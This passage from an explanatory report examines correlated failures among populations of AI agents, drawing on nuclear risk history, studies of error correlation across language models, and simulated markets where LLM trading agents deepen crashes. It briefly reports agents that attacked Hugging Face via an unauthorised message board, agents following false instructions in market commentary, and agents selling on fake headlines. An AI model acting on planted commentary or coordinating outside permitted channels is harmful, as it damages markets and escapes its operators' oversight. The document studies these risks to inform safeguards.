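Proponents support this view with a case from physics. A safety argument of about 30 steps put a particle collider's risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Two researchers did find a flaw in the argument, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, so an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

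Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is usually a guess. Their formula is therefore more useful for identifying estimates that are too low to believe than for producing trustworthy replacements. They do think some small probabilities can be estimated reliably, such as those that lotteries depend on. A second, independent argument makes an estimate much more reliable. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two simulators that leave out the same shared cloud service are not independent, because they have the same flaw.

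### Nuclear power as a test

Nuclear power lets us compare calculated probabilities with a long record of accidents. The first large calculation was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years. The team estimated how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, then used fault trees to combine the results. They put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They acknowledged that nobody could prove that their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total.

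Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts is valid only if the parts fail independently. In March 1975, seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The team did try to allow for such failures. In one calculation, they estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that all three fail is one in a trillion if rods fail independently, and one in a million if all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*,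 called the procedure arbitrary. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would have been hundreds of times higher.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study's overall estimate was too high or too low. The study's treatment of common causes probably made the estimate too low, but the study also didn't account for the staff's ability to improvise, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. They were sure that the stated uncertainty was too small. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, maintains that the study was too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and was probably too pessimistic. In January 1979, ten weeks before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the Commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the Commission did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

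Later studies accounted for common causes more systematically. A simple method uses a beta factor, the share of a part's failures that also affect all its duplicates. Suppose each of three identical pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 1,000,000. With a beta factor of 10%, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,000.

An analyst still has to choose a realistic beta factor. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if each generator independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

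Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. The table compares this record with several calculations. The range for American plants comes from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

| Basis | Core damage per reactor per year | Accidents expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
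| 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 |
| Recent calculations for American plants | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 to 1.5 |
| Industry figures for three newer designs | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| World record | 1 in 1,900 | 8 (observed) |

The figures for newer designs look the least believable, although the accidents all happened at older reactors. Raju found that such low figures would be almost impossible to reconcile with the record even if safety had improved exponentially.

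Whether the accident record contradicts the 1975 study depends on which reactors one counts. The world has had about ten times as many accidents as the study's estimate implies. But that record includes Chernobyl and other reactors whose designs the study didn't cover, and the tsunami at Fukushima caused three of the eight accidents. American reactors of the kind the study covered had one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, as the study estimated, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17%, so the American record doesn't refute the estimate.

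Siu and colleagues, writing for the Commission, object to pooling the world's reactors because plants differ and have changed over time. They also list other researchers' estimates from the accident record, which range from one in 10,000 to one in 500 depending on what each counted. Still, they think a large gap between the accident record and the calculations should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, also consider the calculations a weak guide to the overall level of risk and recommend combining them with accident statistics.

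This history supports the sceptics more on very small probabilities than on moderate ones. Probabilities are harder to estimate for populations of AI agents, because their models change far more often than a reactor's equipment does.

### Limits instead of estimates

Sceptics recommend measures that work whatever the probability is. A hard limit caps how much an agent can sell or borrow. An automatic halt stops a system when a measured quantity, such as a price fall or queue length, passes a set level. Separation keeps groups of agents from depending on the same software, staff or services, so that one fault can't stop them all.

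The San Francisco stoppage prompted proposals of this kind. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, said the problem should have been obvious because California often loses power (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). She and Philip Koopman want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Koopman also told Tech Newsday that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began (*Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*). Years earlier, city agencies had objected in a filing on behalf of San Francisco that the state was letting Waymo start commercial service with no limit on its area,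 hours or number of cars.

A regulator can set a fairly precise condition on fleet size without estimating how often blackouts happen. In the invented fleet described earlier, ten operators could keep up with about 600 cars. The regulator could therefore allow 60 cars per operator, and a company that wanted to run 1,000 cars would need 17 operators.

Lewis and colleagues made a similar suggestion for reactors. Most triggers of common-cause failures, such as fires, earthquakes and floods, are known and fit on a short list. If a plant has adequate defences against each, arguments about how to calculate common-cause failures matter much less.

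### Choosing among limits

The best reply to the sceptics is that someone still has to choose the limits, which means comparing risks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis on one version of its software, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops every car. It could instead run each quarter of the fleet on a separate version with the same 1% chance. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing all 1,000 cars at once falls to one in 100 million, but the chance of losing at least 250 in a given year rises to about 4%. Whether separation is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose 1,000 cars than 250.

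A model can be useful for comparing designs even if its absolute probabilities are wrong. If it underestimates every design's risk by a factor of 50, it still ranks the safest design first. The Commission accepted this reasoning in 1979. The instructions Hendrie sent with its statement allowed staff to use the study's estimates to compare designs if they took account of the review's criticisms, but not to use them as the main basis for any decision.

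Three Mile Island is good evidence for the ranking reply. The 1975 study had identified small leaks of cooling water, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's priorities didn't reflect this. The 1979 accident involved all three. The reactor shut down unexpectedly, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

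The reply fails when a model leaves out something that affects the options differently. An example is the comparison between the three identical pumps from earlier and two pumps of different designs, where each pump has the same 1 in 100 chance of failing.

| | Three identical pumps | Two different pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all fail, ignoring common causes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
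| Chance that all fail, if identical pumps share 10% of their failures | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The identical pumps appear 100 times safer when the model leaves out common causes of failure, but the different pumps appear about ten times safer when it includes them. The same reversal could happen if an operator compared three copies of one language model with two unrelated models for checking an agent's trades. Leaving out ageing could distort a comparison between an old reactor and a new one, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, complains that nuclear risk studies assume ageing does no damage.

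Rankings also become less trustworthy when an operator uses the simulator to search for the best design. If the operator simulates 1,000 sets of trading rules and picks the one with the fewest collapses, some of the best scores will belong to sets whose failures the simulator can't produce. The more sets the operator tries, the more likely it is to pick one of these.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best option is worth its cost. Suppose a limit on agents' trades costs $10 million a year and would help prevent a collapse costing $10 billion. On average, the limit pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a collapse by more than one in 1,000. An operator can decide this without an exact probability if there is good reason to believe that the reduction is above or below that level. For cases with little data, Lewis and colleagues similarly recommended upper and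 lower bounds over a single number, as long as the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

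## How strongly do agents fail together?

As with the backup pumps in the previous section, a population's risk of mass failure depends less on how often each agent fails than on how often agents fail together. The usual measure is the correlation r between the failures of two agents. It is 0 if one agent's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, and 1 if they always fail together.

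### How correlation changes the tail

Suppose that each of N agents fails with probability p on a given day, and that every pair has correlation r. The share of agents that fail has an average of p and a variance of

p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]

The first term in the square brackets shrinks as the population grows, because independent failures average out, but the second stays the same. With independent agents the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of agents, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated population:

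effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

This never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.01, even a million agents vary as much as 100 independent ones.

Now take 10,000 agents with p = 0.001, so that ten fail on an average day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least 1% of them (100 agents) fail on the same day is below 10⁻⁶⁰. To get the chance for correlated agents, an analyst needs a model of how the correlation arises, and a common choice is the beta-binomial. Each day, all agents have the same chance of failing, Q, but Q differs from day to day. Once the day's Q is set, the agents fail independently. Q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

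a = p(1/r − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/r − 1)

With r = 0.01, a is 0.099 and b is about 98.9. On about 63% of days no agent fails, but on about 2.5% of all days, or nine days a year, at least 100 fail. A correlation this small is easy to miss, because when one agent fails, the chance that a particular other agent fails that day rises only from 0.1% to 1.1%.

| Correlation | Effective number of agents | Chance that at least 1% fail | Chance that at least 10% fail |
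|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | lower still |
| 0.001 | 909 | 1 in 14,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.5% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every row averages ten failures a day. Higher correlation concentrates those failures in fewer, worse days, so as r rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance of losing at least 1% falls slightly while the chance of losing at least 10% rises more than 6,000-fold.

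The tail also depends on the choice of model. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), which models company loan defaults with the beta distribution, treats the distribution's exact shape as less important than p and r except at the extreme percentiles, which is where catastrophes lie. Suppose that all 10,000 agents fail together on one day in 100,000 and otherwise fail independently, with p still at 0.001. The correlation is again 0.01, but the chance that at least 1% fail is now one in 100,000, compared with 2.5% in the beta-binomial model. The chance that at least 10% fail is also one in 100,000, which is about 26 times as high as in that model. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) also reports that the distribution of the number of loan defaults depends strongly on how the model links the borrowers.

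### Common cause and contagion

Agents can fail together because of a common cause, such as a flaw in a shared model or a false headline they all read, or through contagion from one agent to another. Daily failure counts may not show which happened. The beta-binomial model, for example, also describes a form of contagion. Suppose agents act one after another, and if k of the first n have failed, the next fails with probability (a + k)/(a + b + n). With the figures above, the first agent has a 0.1% chance of failing. If it fails, the second has a 1.1% chance, and if both fail, the third has a 2.1% chance. The total number of failures then has the same distribution as when all agents share a daily Q.

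Contagion and shared flaws need different remedies, because cutting the links between agents stops contagion but leaves a flaw in their shared model untouched. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical study by two Federal Reserve economists, proves that when a fleet shares a model, adding agents can't reduce its extreme losses below a certain floor. The study also describes a case between the two, in which agents defer to one another more under stress and the fleet acquires a common factor even though no outside shock has hit all of them. Its numerical parameters are only illustrative, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in practice.

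An experiment can separate the effect of a common cause from the effect of interaction. The experimenter first gives all the agents the same inputs without letting them interact, so any correlation between their failures must come from a common cause. The experimenter then lets them interact and measures how much the correlation rises. Separating the two effects is much harder after a real incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared an unauthorised message board, but Wu and colleagues note that the board's existence doesn't explain how the agents first converged on it. They may have had similar task inputs or found it independently.

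### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents had to build a computer game. They all started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code project) named "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of all pairs of agents therefore chose the same name, although the range of possible names was practically unlimited.

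Making the same choice is only a nuisance when agents pick a name, but it did more damage when they shared a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. San Francisco's stalled robotaxis overloaded their remote staff in much the same way.

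Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if all of them do it. The agents, who could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, sharply reducing their rewards.

These are striking examples rather than measured rates, and Anthropic did not run the same tests on groups of people. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would when they all face the same situation, as trading agents do in a market crash.

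Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Ten agents built on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty agents were equivalent to only about 1.5. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

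Part of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. In one family of models, the correlation rose after this stage from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all these figures.

### Different models

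Using models from several companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. A majority vote of all nine did about as well as the best single model.

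These results also test the beta-binomial model. The nine models had an average error rate of 32.5% and an average correlation of 0.39. From those two numbers alone, the beta-binomial model predicts that all nine would be wrong on 47 questions and all nine would be right on 288. The actual counts were 51 and 290. The fit is good, although errors this common don't test the far tail.

Other studies give similar figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models sort software. The effective number below for the three forecasting models comes from applying the formula to their average correlation.

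| Study | Agents or models | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten agents with the average correlation between different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Five models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
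| Guneet Kohli | Nine models from seven companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |

People's errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which caps the effective size of a human crowd at about 3 to 10. A correlation of 0.77 lowers that cap to 1.3.

Models also tend to make the same mistake. This matters more for a market than being wrong at the same time, because errors cancel if half of the agents wrongly buy and half wrongly sell. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two sets of test results. In one set, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Having the same developer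 raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more, even across companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models of the same family and unrelated ones.

Some mixtures are still much better than others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models, where the same model could be used more than once. xAI's Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but removing it hurt the best team most because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The test had only 113 questions, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the effect. An operator who wants diversity should therefore measure how much the models' errors overlap instead of counting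 suppliers.

None of these correlations can be used directly in the calculation for 10,000 agents, because they describe everyday mistakes, and failures that happen once in 1,000 days may be more or less correlated. Measuring the correlation between such rare failures directly would take many trials. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, two agents fail together in about 11 of every million trials, so observing 100 joint failures would take about 9 million.

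### When agreement steadies a market

Agents that act alike can also make a market safer, if their trades push the price towards a share's true value. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations, and separated the part of each trade that did this from the part that didn't. The second part was correlated across models. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models would not bring it below 0.010, a reduction that about two independent models would achieve. More capable models were more strongly correlated with each other, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models.

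Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Agents built on one model received a noisy signal of the true value and traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. As the agents replaced the random traders, the average gap between price and true value shrank, because the agents all bought when the share was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive.

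The outcome reversed when every agent also read eight comments a round claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only agents, the gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model. The false comments also told the agents to trade on a lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily agents follow instructions in market commentary.

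Agreement can therefore reduce risk when the shared signal is right and increase it when the signal is wrong. Even a correct signal can destabilize prices if the agents trade too heavily for the size of the market. Suppose a share is $20 too cheap. If the agents' orders move the price by half the gap each round, the gap falls to $10 and then $5. If their orders move the price by two and a half times the gap, the share becomes $30 too expensive, then $45 too cheap, and the error keeps growing.

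The experiment varied the number of agents but not the correlation between them, so it doesn't show whether an equally well-informed but more varied population would have done better.

### Rules that sell at the same time

A market has many shares, and agreement about which ones to buy need not lead to a general sell-off. Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated agents that manage clients' savings across 20 large American shares, using daily returns from 1990 to 2022. These agents follow equations instead of running on language models. Each agent's opinion has one component common to all models, one specific to its provider and one specific to its client. With many clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

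1/[(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

h is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from individual clients, which Kohli sets at 0.4. The correlation between different providers' models, c, is 0.48. H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli puts it at 0.66, based on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had about 80% of the market. The result is 2.0 decision-makers, however many clients there are. It would be only 3.5 even if every client used a different provider. This estimate does not independently support the finding by Ross and colleagues, because Kohli took c from their paper.

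The agents also apply automatic rules. Half of them reduce a client's shareholdings when recent price swings exceed a limit. If the limit is 12% a year and the estimated swings reach 18%, the agent sells a third of the holdings. About 30% of agents halve a client's shareholdings after the portfolio loses more than 15%. Price swings rise for everyone at once, so these rules make many agents sell on the same day, regardless of their opinions.

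Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by the agents that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded. With agents managing 5% of the market, it was about 1.4%. He then tested several changes:

| Change | Effect on the size of this fall |
|---|---|
| Spread clients equally over ten providers | no measurable change |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limit the agents' total trading when it becomes heavy | 35% smaller |
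| Give clients' rules different settings | 52% smaller |
| All of these except the change of providers | 63% smaller |

The 63% reduction had no measurable cost to clients. Changing providers made no difference because opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. If every agent sells $1 million of one company's shares to buy $1 million of another's, the first price falls and the second rises, but little money leaves the market. But the rules made agents sell across all their holdings in proportion. Kohli also replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the three changes to trading and rules.

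Concentration did matter when an error affected only one provider's agents. False information that reached only the largest provider's agents, about 80% of the total, caused a fall of 1.05%. With ten equal providers, the same false information reaching one provider's agents caused a fall of 0.19%.

The simulation probably understates the danger of shared models, because its agents' opinions change their portfolios only slightly. The language-model agents that Wang and Saxena tested could sell whole positions within one decision cycle after reading a fake headline. Kohli's result is strong evidence that using different models is not enough to prevent a sell-off if the agents follow similar rules, but much weaker evidence that sharing a model is harmless.

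### What to measure

An evaluator should therefore measure the correlation between agents' actions, including actions triggered by automatic rules around the model. Most studies compare agents' opinions, which are a poor substitute. Kohli tested this on 240 simulated markets with different settings, using the first half of each to forecast the rare falls in the second. An index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation. The correlation of opinions explained 12%, and provider concentration explained none. The test favoured the index because the index uses the same formula for price effects as the simulation.

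The measurement also has to cover stressful conditions. In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, almost all of the risk of collapse came from rare days of bad news. Yet the correlation between two agents' initial decisions to sell is zero on ordinary days and only about 0.0002 over all days. By the formula, the population is equivalent to about 830 independent agents, which understates the risk. Real share prices also move together more under stress. In Kohli's data, their average correlation was 0.18 in calm markets and 0.48 in stressed ones.

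A better test would put all the agents through many different shocks and record how much they sell, borrow or request in each. Running every shock with and without contact between the agents would separate contagion from common causes. The number of shocks matters more than the number of agents, because each shock reveals only one value of Q, the chance of failure that all the agents share. One shock can't show how widely Q varies, even with 10,000 agents to measure it very precisely, so it is better to test 100 agents under 100 shocks.

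## Do simulated markets of agents reproduce real crashes?

Testing agents under many simulated shocks helps only if the simulated market responds to their trades roughly as a real one would. Markets are the best place to check this, because exchanges record every order, cancellation and trade, including those made during crashes. A simulator that looks realistic on ordinary days can still produce extremes that are too mild or too rare, so it has to match crashes too.

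### Building a market from its traders

An agent-based model is a simulation that represents each actor separately and lets the system's behaviour arise from their interaction. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future*, describe a model of the market in which the flash crash of 2010 began. They used regulators' data to sort its traders into types:

| Type | Number of traders | Average time between orders | Share of trading |
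|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 38% |
| Opportunistic traders, who avoid large positions | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 33% |
| Fundamental traders, who steadily buy or steadily sell | 2,544 | 1 minute | 18% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 10% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 2 hours | 1% |

Each simulated trader randomly picks an order's size and its distance from the last price, using probabilities drawn from real orders by traders of that type. Economists call such agents zero-intelligence because they have no strategy, although the high-frequency traders here tend to buy when buy orders outnumber sell orders and to sell when the reverse is true.

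The orders go into an order book, which fills the best-priced orders first and, among those at the same price, the earliest first. Suppose buyers are waiting for 20 contracts at 1,000 points, 30 at 999.75 and 50 at 999.50. An order to sell 60 takes all the contracts wanted at the top two prices and 10 at the third, so the price drops by half a point. If buyers wanted only a tenth as many contracts at each price, the same order would exhaust all three levels and push the price down further. The orders determine the price, so the model needs no separate formula for it.

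The last step is calibration, adjusting the model until it resembles the real market. Hayes and colleagues matched the traders' activity to the data and shrank the market to 1/32 of its real size. At that scale, the model would have had only half a high-frequency trader, so they used several slower ones instead.

### Why several models fit the same crash

Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, applied this kind of model to the crash of 6 May 2010. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, report that the model reproduced the steep fall and quick recovery, as did three others with different mixtures of fast and slow traders.

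A fall and a recovery give a modeller few facts to match, and these models have many adjustable settings, so different mechanisms can produce the same price curve while implying very different probabilities of a crash. For example, a modeller could reproduce the curve of 6 May 2010 with three versions of a model that differ in what a crash requires. Suppose that sales as large as the one that day happen five times a year. If such a sale is enough to cause a crash, there should be five crashes a year. If the market must also be as short of buyers as it is on one day in 50, there should be one crash every ten years. If fast traders must then also start passing contracts among themselves, which they do one time in ten, there should be one crash every century.

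Records of individual accounts help narrow the choice of model. The real high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so a model in which they hold 20,000 is wrong even if it matches the price well.

Paulin and colleagues adjusted their simulated market to produce flash crashes, so those crashes don't test whether it reproduces real ones. They used it to study how forced sales spread a crash between funds that borrow to buy some of the same assets. In some conditions, more overlap between the funds' holdings made the system more stable, which surprised the researchers. Nobody has a set of real crashes with different amounts of overlap to check this result against.

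Hayes and colleagues warn that agent-based models do not accurately predict quantities such as volatility, but think the models can show how an outcome changes as a rule gets stricter. They simulated a rule that makes traders wait a minimum time, up to 1.25 seconds, before changing or cancelling an order. Volatility fell as the minimum time rose, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed slightly. High-frequency firms had said they would respond to such a rule by placing orders further from the current price, which would widen the gap. Hayes and colleagues assumed that traders would not change their behaviour, so the simulation didn't test the firms' objection.

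Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used a simulated market to develop indicators that signal a likely flash crash about a minute ahead, and confirmed their findings with real orders from two exchanges. Such indicators can be useful even if the simulator produces crashes far too often or too rarely.

### Feeding language models' decisions into a market

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, let language-model agents trade in a simulated auction. The agents sold investments that had gained value too readily, held those that had lost value too long, and expected recent price movements to continue. As in a classic 1988 experiment with human traders, an excess of buy orders helped predict later prices, and the agents traded more when they disagreed more. The study compares the agents with small laboratory markets, not with a recorded crash. The 1988 experiment is also well known,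 so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

Wang and Saxena studied crashes directly. They first measured how three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, managed a holding of 300 shares. They gave each model 108 market situations, three times each. In half of the situations, an unsourced headline reported that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in up to 89% of cases when the price had dropped sharply and the holding was losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall.

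The researchers then built a market in which up to 800 simple agents act with these measured probabilities, each deciding once every four minutes. The market has no order book. Every second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when prices are volatile. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below the true value of $100.

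These settings largely determine how deep a crash is before any agents join. To imitate 2010, Wang and Saxena had a program sell 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second. The value traders buy that many once the price is 733/80, or about $9.20, too low. The simulated fall was 9.2%, close to the real one, which they put at about 9%, because they chose a sale of the right size. With half as many value traders, the fall doubled to 18.4%. The informative result is how much the agents add to the fall, which reached 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. Luna agents added nothing because they don't sell on price alone.

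The false headline, by contrast, lowered the price by only 0.1% in a market without agents. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs, with 150 agents in 30%, with 200 in 92%, and with 300 in every run. The 200 agents hold only 60,000 shares, half as many as a smaller selling program sold over ten minutes without causing a crash. But nearly all of them sell within four minutes, in blocks of 300 shares, at about 233 shares a second compared with the program's 200.

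These rates apply only after a false headline has appeared, and they are least precise where crashes are rare. Each rate comes from 50 runs, so a rate of 2% means one crash, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 11%.

Wang and Saxena varied their assumptions in 15 settings, and the timing of decisions affected the headline result most. When agents worked on separate cycles of one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of runs, and 600 did so in 97%. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 always did. Faster decisions made the 2010-sized crash much worse, with 400 DeepSeek agents deepening it to 35.9% when they decided every minute.

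The measured decisions are another source of error, because the probability for each situation comes from nine answers. Redrawing those answers at random changed the 17.3% fall only a little, to between 15.8% and 18.1%. But in the test with the smaller selling program, the same redrawing gave anywhere from 0% to 100% for the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents caused a crash. Gemini rarely sold on price alone, so the result depended on one or two answers. To check the whole method, the researchers also did 15 headline runs in which Luna made the agents' decisions directly for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 14 of them, the same number as with the measured probabilities.

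### Halts that work in the simulation

American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price spends 15 seconds at the edge of a 5% band around its average over the previous five minutes. This never happened in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the average falls along with the price.

Wang and Saxena tested three other safeguards. A fast halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. Hard limits cap each agent's holding and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. The third safeguard lets agents act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

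| | False headline | Smaller selling program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmation of headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The limits work only because they stop an agent from trading. When the researchers replaced them with an automatic sale at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past the 3% threshold. Liquidations by the exchanges set off the same kind of cascade in the cryptocurrency market in October 2025.

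The fast halt also causes false alarms. With 400 Gemini agents, it triggers 2.4 times in an average calm hour, which would be about 16 times in a trading day of six and a half hours. As in the test of the minimum order time, the simulated agents don't adapt, but real owners might learn to sell before the halt takes effect.

### Crashes that are frequent enough but too small

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated market with 66 real crash-like events in Bitcoin futures between 2020 and 2024. The researchers asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, how four types of trader would behave in each phase of a crash. They used its answers to set the behaviour of 100 simulated traders, so no language model trades in the simulation.

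In 500 runs, 17.6% included a fall of at least 1.93% within a second. Settings drawn at random from wide ranges gave 0.8%, and settings from earlier studies gave 15.2%. But the researchers judged these rates against a target of 5% to 40%, not against a measured frequency. Each run started from the conditions around one of the 66 real events, so 17.6% is not the chance of a crash on an ordinary day.

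The sizes of the price movements matched much less well. Pham and colleagues compared them using excess kurtosis, which measures how much the most extreme movements stand out and is zero for a bell curve. It was about 8,582 in the real data and about 29 in the simulation, which is 295 times lower. With the settings from earlier studies, the simulation came closer, at about 77.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers took real data only from the half-hours before and after crashes, whereas the simulated figure pools runs with and without a crash. A single jump can dominate excess kurtosis. If 9,999 price steps each have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, the excess kurtosis is about 2,500, almost entirely because of that one step. Data selected for containing crashes are therefore bound to give a very high figure, and Pham and colleagues treat theirs as an upper benchmark. A realistic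 simulator should give a lower figure, but nobody has worked out how much lower.

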